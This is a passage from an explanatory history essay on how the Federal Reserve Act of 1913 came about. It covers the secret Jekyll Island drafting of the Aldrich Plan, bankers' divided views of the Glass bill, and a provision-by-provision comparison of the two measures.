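They agreed that one institution should hold the banks' reserves and issue an elastic currency, but they disagreed about much else. In a 1935 article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Jekyll Island and the Secret Behind the Fed*, Vanderlip recalled open questions such as whether the banks, the government or both should own the institution, and whether it should deal only with banks. Aldrich wanted a central bank on the European model, but Warburg argued him out of it. They settled on a "Reserve Association" that would deal mainly with banks through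 15 branches. Warburg left unhappy about several points and thought the government should have more say.

Aldrich fell ill soon afterwards, so Vanderlip and Strong prepared the plan for publication. In January 1911 Aldrich presented it to the Commission without telling the other members who had written it. In its final report, the Commission thanked bankers and others for help with "the drafting of its proposals," but said it would be "invidious" to single anyone out.

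The organizers had reason to work in secret because the public distrusted Wall Street, and a bill written by a Morgan partner and the president of National City Bank had little chance in Congress. They would have had the same reason for secrecy whether the bill was good or bad for the public, so the secrecy shows that they feared public opinion but not that they meant harm. Evidence of their aims has to come from what they wrote, which was public from January 1911.

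The secrecy did mislead people, however. In January 1911 business groups from around the country met in Washington and endorsed the principles of a central reserve organization. Their resolution looked like independent support for Aldrich's plan, but Warburg had helped to write both. He made sure the two agreed, though he could not tell his colleagues what Aldrich would propose. He recalled the delegates' delight when they read the plan in the evening papers and saw how closely it matched their resolution.

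A few New York bankers secretly helped to write Aldrich's bill on Jekyll Island, and a government commission then presented it as its own. The bill never became law. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 was a Democratic bill that reused much of Aldrich's technical machinery and put different people in charge of it. The popular conspiracy theory, in which bankers wrote the 1913 Act on Jekyll Island to seize the people's wealth, is right about the secret drafting but wrong about which bill they drafted. The journalist B. C. Forbes published the story in 1916, though few people believed it. The participants denied it until 1930, when Aldrich's biographer told it with their help.

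### How the National Reserve Association would have worked

The plan changed slightly over the following year. In the version that Aldrich (1911) published, only national banks could buy shares. The final bill also admitted state banks and trust companies that met its standards, and renamed the institution the National Reserve Association. Only banks could own its shares, and they could not sell them. Member banks would belong to local associations, which would form 15 districts, each with a branch that held part of its banks' reserves.

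Suppose a country bank in Ohio needs cash for the harvest. It asks its local association to guarantee some of its loans to merchants, which will be repaid within weeks. The association checks the loans and usually takes some security. The district branch then buys them for slightly less than their face value and pays the bank in new notes. When the merchants repay, the bank settles with the branch and the amount of currency in circulation falls again. The Ohio bank no longer has to withdraw its balance from New York banks, so those banks don't have to call in their loans to stockbrokers.

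This would help only banks that held the right kind of loan. A sound bank that had lent its money on farm mortgages, for example, could not use them to get notes. The Association would also gradually replace the national banks as the issuer of currency, which was the opposite of what the asset currency movement had wanted.

The *National Monetary Commission* called its voting system more democratic than any in general use. The Association would have 46 directors:

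| Directors | Who would choose them | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The 15 branch boards, two each | One of each pair could not be an officer or director of a bank or other financial company |
| 9 | The branch boards, with votes in proportion to their banks' shares | No more than one from any district |
| Governor | The president of the United States, from at least three names supplied by the directors | Ten-year term, but the directors could remove him for cause |
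| 2 deputy governors | The directors | The directors could remove them for cause |
| 4 government officials | Members by virtue of their office | The secretaries of the Treasury, of Agriculture, and of Commerce and Labor, and the Comptroller of the Currency |

Small banks also had protection in the local associations. In an association of ten banks, nine small ones could elect three fifths of the board even if the tenth owned most of the shares. The New York district could supply at most three of the 39 directors elected by the branches. On paper, New York could not control the National Reserve Association, but bankers as a group could, because the boards they elected would choose almost all of its directors, including those from outside banking.

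Critics saw an advantage for New York in other parts of the bill. It kept the old rule on counting bankers' balances as reserves and barred the Association from paying interest on deposits, so country banks still had a reason to send their spare money to New York.

### Selling the plan

Aldrich, Vanderlip and Davison won over the heads of the largest banks one by one. In February 1911 about twenty leading bankers from around the country spent three days in Atlantic City reviewing the plan. Warburg says many arrived openly hostile, but they endorsed the plan with slight changes. Aldrich delayed his bill for a year while he sought the support of the American Bankers Association, which endorsed the plan in November 1911. His promise to respect the independence of 25,000 banks had removed the country bankers' main objection to earlier reforms.

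The public was harder to persuade. Warburg chaired the committee that organized the National Citizens' League for the Promotion of a Sound Banking System in the spring of 1911. He thought it would be "fatal" to launch the campaign from New York, so Chicago businessmen ran it, with Laughlin as its active head. Anyone could join for a dollar, but banks were among the largest donors to its fund of about $500,000. The League sent its magazine, *Banking Reform*, mostly to newspaper editors. It also distributed pamphlets and speeches, including *Banking Control* (1911), which Laughlin delivered in Kansas City the same day Aldrich spoke there.

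The League announced in its first press statement that it would campaign on "the general principles of the Aldrich Plan," although it claimed to represent the people and to have no bill of its own. Its work was propaganda in the sense that the plan's supporters paid for it and hid how closely they were involved. It was also a real popular campaign, with thousands of meetings and members in business communities across the country. In an account of the League that Warburg reprinted, A. D. Welton wrote that bankers were friendly but "never keen" on its principles. They cared more about how a new law would affect their own business.

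Laughlin and Warburg soon fell out. The League hired H. Parker Willis, a former student of Laughlin's, to write its handbook, in which he argued that banks should not be allowed to count the Association's notes as reserves. Laughlin agreed. Opponents of counting the notes feared inflation, because a bank that held new notes as reserves could use them to support several times their value in loans. Warburg thought it made no sense for a bank to count a deposit at the Association but not one of its notes, and he was "much chagrined" to find the opposite view in the handbook of a body he had helped to create.

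They also differed over tactics. Laughlin annoyed Aldrich by avoiding any link between the League and Aldrich's name, and later offered to support a Democratic bill if it kept the plan's essential features. The League's New York branch objected strongly. Willis, meanwhile, went to work for Carter Glass, the Virginia Democrat who would write that bill.

### Why the plan was dead by 1912

The Commission sent its bill to Congress in January 1912, when the Democrats already controlled the House. Aldrich had retired from the Senate but insisted on putting his name to the bill, though friends begged him not to. Democrats were unlikely to hand a Republican president such a success, especially one bearing Aldrich's name. Progressive Republicans such as Senator Robert La Follette also saw Wall Street behind the plan. The House banking committee set the bill aside and created two subcommittees, one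 to investigate the "Money Trust", the small group of financiers said to control American credit, and another, under Glass, to write a different bill.

No presidential candidate endorsed the plan (Financial History, 2015). Theodore Roosevelt seemed to like it at a lunch in January 1912, where he joked that Warburg could be "the financial boss" while he was "the political boss." But in August his Progressive Party condemned it for putting the currency "in private hands." President Taft's Republicans avoided the subject.

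The Democratic platform, much of it Bryan's work, opposed "the Aldrich Plan or a central bank." Some Democrats claimed that the convention had approved the words "the Aldrich Plan for a central bank," which would have left room for a different kind of central bank, but Glass considered himself bound by the printed version. Woodrow Wilson, the party's candidate, said that any plan with Aldrich's name on it "must have been drawn in the offices of the few men" who controlled the country's banks and industries. This was close to the truth, though the Jekyll Island meeting was still a secret. In November Wilson won the presidency and his party won both houses of Congress, but the Democrats had not yet told the public what they would create instead of a central bank.

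## Did bankers support the 1913 bill?

Most of the country's leading bankers wanted Congress to pass a banking law in 1913, but many of them attacked the bill it was writing. Their support varied with the month, the audience and the kind of bank. When the Democrats won the November 1912 election, they had no plan to show the public, but Carter Glass had been preparing one since the spring.

### Writing the bill with bankers' advice

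Glass, a newspaper publisher from Lynchburg, Virginia, knew little about banking. Early in 1912 he hired H. Parker Willis as an adviser on the recommendation of his two sons, whom Willis had taught economics. In *The Triumph of Conservatism*, Kolko used Willis's letters to show how closely Willis stayed in touch with his own former teacher, J. Laurence Laughlin of the National Citizens' League. In June 1912 Willis told Laughlin that he had drawn up a bill "along the lines of which you and I spoke."

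Laughlin met Glass on November 14 and wrote three drafts in December. He kept three bankers informed: A. Barton Hepburn of the Chase National Bank in New York, and James Forgan and George Reynolds, who each ran a large bank in Chicago. His last draft, "Plan D", had a central board of 31 members, of whom the banks would choose ten. Laughlin later claimed that the Federal Reserve Act embodied the fundamentals of Plan D, but the dates suggest he had less influence than that. Plan D arrived in Washington on December 22, and four days later Glass and Willis showed Wilson their own outline in Princeton.

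Their outline required every national bank to join a regional reserve bank and to move its reserves there from the city banks. Wilson asked for a board in Washington as a "capstone". Glass suspected that Wilson had been listening to people who wanted to "mask the Aldrich plan," but he agreed. The draft he gave Wilson on January 30, 1913 put at least fifteen regional banks under a commission of nine. The regional banks would elect three members, the president would appoint three, and three officials would sit by virtue of their office. The draft therefore gave bankers only a minority of the seats, months before they began to quarrel publicly with the administration over them.

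Glass's subcommittee held hearings in January and February, and Willis prepared carefully, visiting Hepburn and Warburg beforehand. Both were willing to discuss principles instead of particular plans, since officially no bill existed. Laughlin later described his own testimony as "largely pro forma." Hepburn promised that the American Bankers Association would cooperate on "any good measure," and Warburg said that the Aldrich Plan was only one possible solution. Afterwards Hepburn, Festus Wade of St. Louis and other big-city bankers met privately and decided to support regional banks and improve the plan where they could.

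In April, Glass and Willis described the bill to a committee of the Association. Around the same time, Wilson's adviser Edward House gave Warburg a detailed outline. Warburg wanted three to five regional banks, but most of his other criticisms were technical. At this stage, a few leading bankers knew far more about the bill than the public did and were fairly content with it.

### The Money Trust and the Treasury plan

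Bankers also had reason to fear something worse than the bill. A subcommittee under Arsène Pujo, a Louisiana Democrat, was investigating the "Money Trust". Its lawyer, Samuel Untermyer, produced tables showing that five banking firms held 341 directorships in 112 corporations with a combined capitalization of more than $22 billion. A board seat doesn't give a banker control of a company, so the tables were weaker evidence of control than the newspapers suggested.

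The Pujo hearings turned banking reform into a popular cause. According to the Boston Fed, progressives wanted a reform that would limit the banks' power and put central banking under public control, and bankers generally feared it. Kolko thinks the hearings helped the bankers who wanted a law, because little else had made the public care about one. On March 7, the *Wall Street Journal* expected public interest to push Congress to act early. Pujo and Untermyer had also tried to take the writing of the bill away from Glass, so a banker who disliked Glass's bill could see that the two men might write the next one.

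In May, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo proposed a different plan. In *An Adventure in Constructive Finance*, Glass (1927) recalled that McAdoo handed him an outline for a government bank inside the Treasury, which would issue Treasury notes to replace greenbacks and gold certificates. Glass asked whether he was serious, and McAdoo answered, "Hell, yes!" McAdoo believed that practical bankers favored the idea, and he named Reynolds as one of them.

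Glass telegraphed the bankers he knew. Hepburn replied that McAdoo's plan for a bank run by the Treasury had "fatal objections," and Forgan called it "unworthy of serious consideration." Reynolds wrote that he had told the Treasury the plan was "entirely unsound, un-American," though he admitted trying not to antagonize anyone there. He added that fear of such a scheme might make some rigid bankers "a little more yielding" about Glass's bill. Glass read parts of this letter to Wilson, and on June 9 McAdoo dropped his plan. The replies show that these bankers preferred Glass's bill to McAdoo's plan, but they are weaker evidence that the bankers liked the bill itself.

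### Who would sit on the Board?

Senator Robert Owen of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate banking committee, wanted the government to choose every member of the Board, and so did Bryan, Wilson's secretary of state. Owen knew the business, having been president of a bank for ten years. Glass wanted the banks to keep their minority of seats. He wrote to Wilson on June 18 that leaving them out would be "an almost irretrievable mistake." Wilson sided with Owen and Bryan.

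Glass then took a delegation from the Association's currency commission, its committee on banking legislation, to the White House. By his account, he did so with some satisfaction because he shared their view that bankers should sit on the Board, but as they argued for it he began to regret putting Wilson through the meeting. Then Wilson asked Forgan and Wade "in what civilized country of the earth" private interests sat on important government boards. Nobody answered, though Warburg later pointed out that they could have named England and Germany. The story comes from Glass, who published it fourteen years later, so the wording may be partly his own, but there is no doubt that Wilson refused to give bankers seats on the Board.

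The bankers got a Federal Advisory Council instead of seats on the Board. The council was made up of bankers and could only advise the Board. Glass wrote that Wilson asked for it at this meeting as compensation. Kolko found that the lawyer Louis Brandeis had suggested such a council to Wilson on June 14, ten days before the meeting.

Glass also made financial concessions to Reynolds and Sol Wexler, a New Orleans banker. He agreed to restore a provision for retiring the old bond-backed notes, and to give the Board the power, after three years, to let banks count some of their balances with correspondent banks as reserves. Without that change, the city banks stood to lose those balances. According to Glass, Wexler and Reynolds promised in return to support the bill "with enthusiasm."

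A few days later Wexler wrote, with Reynolds's approval, that the two of them could not support the bill as drawn. Glass was furious and removed the reserve clause. Wexler replied that Glass had misunderstood them and that neither man had promised to oppose the bill. Reynolds wrote on July 7 that he hoped it would pass with changes. No record of the conversation settles who was right, but an admission in Glass's memoir helps the bankers' side. He had felt "absolutely certain" that the Board would never use its discretion as they imagined, so he thought the concession he had given them was worthless.

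Bankers now took their objections to the public. In a speech published as *The Administration Currency Bill* (1913), Reynolds told the Minnesota Bankers' Association on July 10 that he discussed the bill "with conflicting emotions" because he thought early legislation imperative. Forgan examined the bill section by section in *Review of Proposed Banking and Currency Bill*. The bill required a national bank to subscribe for shares in its regional bank equal to 20 percent of its own capital, half of it in cash. The final Act reduced the subscription to 6 percent of capital and surplus, so objectors won at least this concession.

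### Small banks and thin evidence

The bankers who wrote to Glass ran large banks in large cities. Nobody polled the rest of the country's roughly 25,000 banks, and the few attempts to gauge their opinion give little evidence of their views. In July the *Chicago Banker*, a trade paper, reported that bankers in 42 smaller cities of the West and South favored the bill in 22, opposed it in 10 and were divided in 10. Opinion was more favorable in the Northwest than in the North, Central and Midwestern states. The survey counted cities rather than banks, so a city with three bankers counted as much as one with thirty, and it left out the largest cities and the villages.

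The president of the Massachusetts Bankers Association wrote to 300 bankers in his state to ask what they thought of the bill. Fourteen replied, less than 5 percent, and they may have been the ones with the strongest views. Kolko interprets the low response as indifference. He reports that a man in DeFuniak Springs, Florida, sent the Senate committee more signatures for his own money scheme than either supporters or opponents of the Glass bill could gather.

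Harry Wheeler, the president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, toured the country that summer. He told Laughlin that merchants deeply wanted the law while the banks were "very much divided," and advised Glass to try to persuade the country bankers. In his memoir, Glass gives the plausible explanation that country banks resented any interference with their city correspondents, although they also feared the big banks. The bill would also move their reserves out of city accounts that paid interest.

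Bankers' views of the bill depended on their bank's charter as well as its size, since only national banks had to join the new system. According to *Co-Creation*, a paper for the Business History Conference, national banks lobbied for some of the powers that state banks and trust companies already had, and those rivals objected. The American Bankers Association had a separate division for each type of bank, and the divisions often worked against one another. These disputes left the Democrats freer to write the bill the way they wanted.

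### Chicago and Boston

The Association's currency commission invited delegates from state associations and clearing houses to meet in Chicago on August 22 and 23. Forgan, who had helped Glass against McAdoo in June, now wanted the meeting to oppose the bill outright, but a large majority voted him down. Hepburn and Reynolds persuaded the delegates to propose amendments instead. Hepburn argued that the bill already adopted "the principles of a central bank," so bankers should ask Congress to apply them correctly.

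The meeting then united, judging by the title of the American Bankers' Association's *Report unanimously adopted by representatives of State bankers' associations* (1913). The substantial amendments would have made membership voluntary for national banks and reduced the Board's power over the regions. Kolko thinks the organizers meant them largely as a bargaining position.

Glass meanwhile had to defeat a revolt by farm Democrats, who thought the bill favored the banks. He used the revolt to press his banking friends, warning Wade and others that unless conservative bankers supported the bill, they would get a worse law or none. The House passed the bill on September 18 by 287 votes to 85.

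The Association's annual convention opened in Boston on October 6. More than 2,000 bankers voted on the Chicago amendments, and *Bankers Condemn Measure*, a newspaper report, recorded one dissenting voice. The currency commission's report attacked government control as "socialistic." Over 700 country bankers held their own conference, described in *Country Bankers Condemn Banking System Proposed*. They agreed that the country needed a new system and praised the administration for trying to create one, but warned that very few country banks would join unless Congress amended the bill. They claimed to represent about 75 percent of the country's banks, although 700 bankers could have come from at most one bank in thirty.

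The same convention also commended the president, the Treasury secretary and Congress for their efforts, and promised "hearty support" for "proper legislation." Kolko describes this as a separate resolution that friends of the bill introduced instead of trying to defeat the hostile report, and says it passed unanimously. The newspaper's account describes it as part of the resolutions that endorsed the report. Either way, a banker could consistently vote for both, because "proper legislation" might mean the Glass bill or something quite different.

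Hepburn's conduct at the Boston meeting is puzzling. He chaired the commission that wrote the hostile report, then seconded the resolution praising Wilson. In mid-October he said that the bill contained "many features that are fundamentally sound," but that it needed criticism more than praise. He may have been bluffing to win concessions. He also had to speak for an association that included both Forgan and the 700 country bankers, and his committee may have been angrier than he was.

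### Vanderlip's rival plan

In October 1913 the bill was before the Senate banking committee, where hearings had dragged on since early September. On October 23 Frank Vanderlip of National City Bank, who had helped write the Aldrich Plan, gave the committee a plan for a single central bank. The plan was a surprise because it put the bank entirely under government control. A week later he explained it to a convention of investment bankers in Chicago, in *A Plan for a Government Central Bank* (Vanderlip 1913).

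The bank would have about $100 million in capital, which the government or the public would supply. Commercial banks would have no say in running it. The president would appoint a board of seven men to fourteen-year terms, one ending every two years, so that even a president who served eight years could expect to replace only a bare majority. The bank would issue notes on its own credit.

Vanderlip said that the House bill was 80 percent good, but he compared it to an omelet with one bad egg in five. The bad egg was what he called fiat money, because the notes would be debts of the government, which would hold no reserve of its own to pay them. Glass answered that gold worth a third of the notes and sound business loans worth the full amount would back them. Vanderlip also thought that twelve regional banks were too many, since a region where every farmer grew the same crop would need cash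 all at once. The bill let the Board order one Reserve Bank to lend to another, and he called this a "force pump" in the hands of politicians.

Vanderlip denied that he wanted to defeat legislation and said that three senators had asked him for the plan. Kolko does not believe him. Since July Vanderlip had thought that no law might be better than one the bankers could not fully accept, and he was now offering more government control than his fellow bankers had just condemned in Boston. Yet Warburg shared his complaint about the number of regional banks, and a letter to Congress in the National City Bank of New York's *Pending Banking Legislation* (1913) put the mobilization of bank reserves first among the aims of sound legislation. Vanderlip may have cared more about having one strong reserve than about who governed it. His plan delayed the bill, and he said that the committee might otherwise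 have reported unanimously.

Other bankers quickly opposed Vanderlip's plan. Wade wired Wilson that he was "unalterably opposed to obstructing" the bill with a new plan so late. Jacob Schiff, senior partner in Warburg's firm, attacked the scheme in the newspapers on October 27 and called for the Glass bill to pass. After hearing rumors that he himself opposed the bill, James Stillman, chairman of Vanderlip's bank, told his banks not to fight it. Wilson refused to see Vanderlip. *Hitchcock Plan Is Voted Down* reported that on November 3 the Senate committee voted 7 to 4 against a related proposal from Senator Gilbert Hitchcock, a Nebraska Democrat, for a common capital of $100 million under the Board's control.

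Glass and Vanderlip debated at the Economic Club of New York that month, before some 1,100 bankers and businessmen. Both men drew loud applause. Glass recalled winning over an unfriendly crowd, and he quoted *The Outlook*, a weekly magazine, as an impartial account. Kolko notes that *The Outlook* had endorsed the bill several weeks earlier and doubts that the audience was hostile. Vanderlip told the audience that it was unfair to accuse bankers of opposing sound legislation, because for years they had been "almost the sole advocates" of it.

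### The votes, the memoirs and the letters

In mid-December Hitchcock's group seemed close to defeating the bill on the Senate floor. Glass asked Hepburn, Wexler and Reynolds for help, though he had accused two of them of bad faith in July. They joined Wheeler and the National Association of Credit Men in a telegram campaign for the original bill. The Senate passed its version on December 19 by 54 votes to 34. The next day Reynolds wired Glass again to insist that banks be allowed to keep a fourth of their reserves with correspondents, again without success. The House approved the final text on December 22 by 298 to 60. The Senate followed by 43 to 25, and Wilson signed the Act on December 23.

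Glass's memoir describes an "aroused money power" that used "every available battery" against the bill, and Willis's history of the Act gives much the same impression of stubborn hostility. Both men had reasons to remember it this way. They were competing with House, Warburg and others for credit for the Act, and the more opposition it had faced, the more credit they could claim. Glass also wrote that the Association had persuaded the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to condemn the bill, without mentioning that the Chamber's president had helped him save it. But he printed many of the bankers' friendly letters and telegrams in the same book, which suggests they were less hostile than he claimed.

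The letters to Glass are also imperfect evidence, because they come mostly from a dozen or so prominent men who wanted something from him and so had reason to be polite. Hepburn, Wexler, Warburg and even Forgan congratulated him after the bill passed, but it was in their interest to stay on good terms with a congressman who had just rewritten the rules of their business. Private letters between bankers and their allies are better evidence. In February 1914, Warburg wrote to Laughlin, with whom he had quarreled, that the law was on the whole "a great step in advance."

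Aldrich also softened his criticism. In 1913 he wrote to Taft that the bill was "revolutionary in its character." A note to the second edition of Aldrich (1913), *Banking Reform in the United States*, an address he gave that October, credited the Senate and the Democratic caucus with removing many of the objectionable features and predicted that national banks would accept the Act in good faith. Others remained wary. According to *New Bank Law Criticised by Head of Bankers' Body*, the Association's president, Arthur Reynolds, complained to its Richmond convention in October 1914 that the law had not taken the government out of the banking business, and said that only wise management could make "the experiment" succeed.

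## Whose demands did the Act meet?

Glass, Willis and Owen all worked on the bill that Wilson signed in December 1913, and many bankers sought amendments to it. We can judge whose wishes prevailed by comparing it with the bill that some of those bankers had written for themselves. The table shows the Aldrich bill, as the National Monetary Commission sent it to Congress in January 1912, alongside the *Federal Reserve Act* (1913).

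| Provision | Aldrich bill | The Act | Who wanted the Act's version | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | One association with 15 branches | 8 to 12 separate Reserve Banks | Glass and Willis | Vanderlip, who wanted one bank, and Warburg, who wanted three to five |
| Membership | Optional for all banks | Compulsory for national banks, optional for state banks and trust companies | Glass and Willis | National banks that wanted a choice |
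| Share subscription | 20% of a bank's capital, half of it in cash | 6% of capital and surplus, half of it in cash | Forgan and other bankers, who objected to the 20% in the House bill | Supporters of one large common capital, such as Hitchcock |
| Directors of each branch or Reserve Bank | At least 12, chosen by banks or by the directors whom banks had elected, plus a manager | Nine, of whom member banks elect six and the Board appoints three | Glass, who wanted local banks to run the Reserve Banks | The largest banks, whose extra shares brought no extra votes |
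| Central board | 46 directors, 39 of them elected through the branches | Two officials and five members appointed by the president | Owen, Bryan and Wilson | The American Bankers Association, and Glass |
| Who stands behind the notes | The association | The United States, with a first claim on the Reserve Bank's assets | Owen and Bryan | Vanderlip and others who feared fiat money |
| Reserve | 50% of notes and deposits, in gold or other lawful money | 40% of notes, in gold, and 35% of deposits, in gold or other lawful money | Supporters of strict gold backing, who got more than the House bill's one third | Owen, who conceded the increase |
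| Farm credit | Farm loans with up to four months to run, on the same terms as business loans | Farm loans with up to six months to run, against 90 days for business loans | Farm Democrats and country bankers | Bankers who wanted the Reserve Banks to hold only short loans |
| Dividend | 4%, rising to at most 5% | 6% | Unclear, though member banks gained | The Treasury, which received what was left over |
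| Foreign branches | Banks could own shares in special companies for foreign business | National banks with at least $1 million of capital and surplus could open their own, if the Board agreed | The Commission and large city banks | European banks that financed American trade |

Warburg printed the Aldrich bill and the Federal Reserve Act in parallel columns and called their differences on capital "immaterial," but a bank that had to buy the shares might have disagreed. Under the Aldrich bill, a bank with $100,000 of capital and a surplus of $50,000 would have paid in $10,000 and earned at most $500 a year in dividends. Under the Act, it paid in $4,500 and earned $270. If it lent the $5,500 difference at 6 percent, it would earn another $330, for a total of $600.

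The two plans' gold rules are also more alike than they look. The Aldrich bill set a higher requirement, 50 percent, but the association could subtract half the value of the bonds it bought from national banks before calculating its reserve. The Commission expected it to buy about $700 million of them, so about $350 million of notes would have needed no reserve. The Act let the Board suspend any reserve requirement for thirty days and renew the suspension repeatedly, although the Board had to tax the shortfall.

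### How banks elect six of nine directors

Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, three in each of three classes. Member banks elect classes A and B, and so choose six of the nine. Class A directors represent the member banks. Class B directors must work in commerce, farming or industry in the district, and may not be officers, directors or employees of a bank. The Board appoints the class C directors, who may not even own bank shares.

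Suppose a district has 300 member banks. The chairman sorts them by size into three groups of 100. Each bank names an elector, the electors rank the candidates, and each group fills one seat in class A and one in class B. The 100 largest banks choose two directors, even if they own most of the shares, and the 200 smaller banks choose four. The Aldrich bill would have filled a third of the elected seats on each branch board by votes in proportion to shares.

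The banks' majority gave them less control than it seems, because the Board could remove any director or officer of a Reserve Bank. One of the class C directors served as both chairman and "Federal reserve agent", the Board's representative at the bank. A Reserve Bank that wanted notes had to apply to the agent and hand over business loans of equal value as security, and the Board could refuse. If five members agreed, the Board could also order one Reserve Bank to lend to another, the "force pump" that Vanderlip had attacked.

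The Act is less clear about interest rates. Each Reserve Bank set its own rate for buying loans, "subject to review and determination" by the Board. The phrase could mean that the Board had the power to veto a rate or that it had the power to set one itself. *Equality of Agriculture* (Ferguson and Mickelson, 2026) reports that the legal historian Peter Conti-Brown found that such vague phrases helped win votes and let every faction claim victory.

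### A Board without serving bankers

Wilson refused in June 1913 to give the banks seats on the Board, and the Act also barred Board members from being officers or directors of any bank or owning bank shares. They could not take a job with a member bank until two years after they left office. But at least two of the five appointed members had to have experience in banking or finance, so a retired banker could serve, and so could an active one who resigned and sold his shares, as Warburg did in 1914.

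The appointed members served ten-year terms, one of which ended every two years, and the president could remove them only for cause. These rules gave the Board less protection from politics than they appear to. The secretary of the Treasury and the Comptroller of the Currency also had seats, so a president could expect to name four of the seven members within a single term. Where the Board's powers appeared to conflict with those of the Treasury secretary, the secretary prevailed.

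The Act gave the banks the Federal Advisory Council as a consolation. The directors of each Reserve Bank choose one member every year, and the council meets in Washington at least four times a year. It can question the Board, ask for information and make recommendations on almost anything the system does, but it has no vote. The Act does not require members to be bankers, but the banks elect a majority of the directors who choose them.

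The Boston Fed's history describes the Aldrich plan's central board as overwhelmingly made up of bankers. That is a slight exaggeration, since bankers could have held at most 27 of the 46 seats. The larger change was that banks elected none of the members of Wilson's board.

### What the farm Democrats wanted

Owen had been working on the currency problem since 1893, when his small bank in Muskogee, in what is now Oklahoma, lost half its deposits in the panic. Five years later he went to Europe and questioned the heads of the Bank of England and of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank. He concluded that panics came from a sudden shortage of cash. He wanted the Treasury to lend emergency notes to any bank that could offer good security, and to charge enough that banks would return the notes when the panic ended. A Senate ally proposed this in 1900 as an amendment to a banking bill, and Aldrich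 blocked it.

Owen credited the Aldrich Plan with an elastic currency but complained that the currency would expand only when "the gentlemen in control permitted it." He thought Glass and Willis's draft had the same fault, and wrote on his copy that it was "seriously defective in giving Banks control of the system." He and Bryan wanted the government to choose the whole Board and issue the notes, and they won on both points.

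Reserve Banks could obtain Federal Reserve notes only against short-term loans for producing or moving goods, a rule economists call the real bills doctrine. Ferguson and Mickelson argue that farm Democrats were among the rule's strongest supporters, because it let a country bank turn a farmer's debt into cash as easily as a city bank could turn a merchant's. Historians have often treated the rule instead as a victory for conservative city banks.

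The date when a bank could sell a loan mattered a great deal to farmers. Suppose a cotton grower borrows from a country bank on March 1 and promises to repay on November 1, after selling the crop. Under the Aldrich bill, the bank could have sold this loan to the National Reserve Association from July 1, four months before it was due, and only with a guarantee from the other banks in its local association. (The Commission's report gave the limit as 90 days, but the bill set it at four months.) Under the Act, the bank could sell the loan from May 1 without a guarantee from its neighbors. A merchant's loan with the same dates would not have qualified until early August.

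This was a real but limited gain. The Board decided how much of these longer farm loans each Reserve Bank could hold, as a percentage of its capital, and the Reserve Banks could not buy farm mortgages. The Act did let national banks outside New York, Chicago and St. Louis lend on farm land for up to five years, but the Aldrich bill had contained a similar clause, so this was hardly a concession to the farm Democrats. The rule that kept stock market loans out of the Reserve Banks was hardly a concession either. Farmers had long resented the flow of their money to stockbrokers, but the men at Jekyll Island had written the exclusion into their own bill.

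Robert Henry of Texas, who led the farm Democrats' revolt in the House, wanted the government to issue notes against warehouse receipts for cotton, corn and wheat. Congress only confirmed that loans secured by "staple agricultural products" could qualify if they met the other conditions. It also left out deposit insurance, another old demand of the farm movement. Farmers had to wait for cheap long-term credit until the Federal Farm Loan Act of 1916. An essay on the history site Bunk traces that law to a promise farmers won from Wilson by lobbying during the 1913 debate.

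Another Texan, Oscar Callaway, doubted that the victory would last. He praised the current administration but told the House that nothing in the text prevented influence from gathering in New York again. The only protection he saw was "faith in man, fallible man," and he expected bankers to overlook nothing in their interest.

### Did farmers make the Act?

In *Roots of Reform*, the political scientist Elizabeth Sanders argues that farmers of the South, Midwest and West were the main force behind most of the laws that extended national control over private economic power in this period. She finds it ironic that farm Democrats were so proud of the Federal Reserve Act, and Republicans from the industrial states so alarmed by it, since few people now think of the Federal Reserve as a democratic institution. One of those Republicans, Senator Elihu Root of New York, called the Act "financial heresy"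 because he expected government notes to cause inflation.

Government notes and public control of the Board both fit Sanders's thesis well, but Carter Glass's views do not. He came from the rural South, yet he wanted bankers on the Board and distrusted government money. Ferguson and Mickelson explain his position by dividing the Southern Democrats into two groups. The agrarians, such as Owen, wanted easier credit for small farmers. The "Bourbons", conservatives such as Glass, shared the northern bankers' belief in strict money but wanted power for bankers in their own states, so a plan with many regional banks suited them.

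Ferguson and Mickelson believe that the final law leaned toward Owen, partly because they compare it with an early Glass-Willis plan in which the Reserve Banks appointed 40 of 43 board members. But Glass's own draft had already reduced the banks to a minority by January 1913. Owen and Bryan removed the banks' remaining seats, a smaller change but the one bankers fought hardest.

The legal scholar Orian Peer (2019), in *Negotiating the Lender of Last Resort*, gives the farm Democrats less credit. He reads the debate as a contest over who would get loans, since a central bank helps the borrowers whose debts it will buy. According to Ferguson and Mickelson, he considers the Act a mainstream Democratic bill with small but real concessions to farmers. The Act's text supports Peer on lending but Sanders on control of the system.

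### Which bankers came out ahead

The Act cut national banks' required reserves, a benefit the Aldrich bill had not offered them. The requirement for deposits payable on demand fell from 25 to 18 percent in New York, Chicago and St. Louis, from 25 to 15 percent in other reserve cities, and from 15 to 12 percent for country banks. The requirement for savings and other time deposits was only 5 percent.

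In return, city banks lost the right to hold country banks' reserves. Before the Act, a country bank with $100,000 of demand deposits needed a reserve of $15,000, of which $9,000 could be a balance with a city bank. The Act lowered the requirement to $12,000. After three years, the bank had to keep at least $4,000 in its vault and $5,000 at the Reserve Bank, with the other $3,000 in either place, and its balance with a city bank no longer counted. The Aldrich bill would have let such balances keep counting. Reynolds of Chicago had pleaded for this, and Glass had refused.

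The Act gave some bankers more of what they wanted than others. The historian Robert Wiebe emphasized how divided businessmen were in the Progressive Era, and the record of 1913 fits his view. Even among Chicago bankers, Forgan had wanted to oppose the bill outright, while Reynolds preferred to amend it.

The Midwest did well in the placement of the Reserve Banks. The Act let the secretaries of the Treasury and Agriculture and the Comptroller of the Currency choose the cities, and only the Federal Reserve Board could review their choices. The Aldrich bill had fixed the number of branches for each part of the country. The comparison below uses that bill's regions.

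| Region | Branches in the Aldrich bill | Reserve Banks chosen in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 1 | 1 (Boston) |
| East | 2 | 2 (New York, Philadelphia) |
| South | 4 | 3 (Richmond, Atlanta, Dallas) |
| Middle West | 4 | 5 (Cleveland, Chicago, Minneapolis, St. Louis, Kansas City) |
| West and Pacific | 4 | 1 (San Francisco) |

The Kansas City bank stood just inside Missouri and mostly served states to its west, so the Middle West's true share was closer to four banks. Even so, the South and West got fewer Reserve Banks than the number of branches Aldrich had offered them. Influence is only one possible reason for this distribution. Primm, in *A Foregone Conclusion*, describes how St. Louis bankers, politicians and businessmen played an important part in making the law. But St. Louis was also one of three central reserve cities, where banks from all over the country kept reserves, so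 it would have been a strong candidate even without political influence.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

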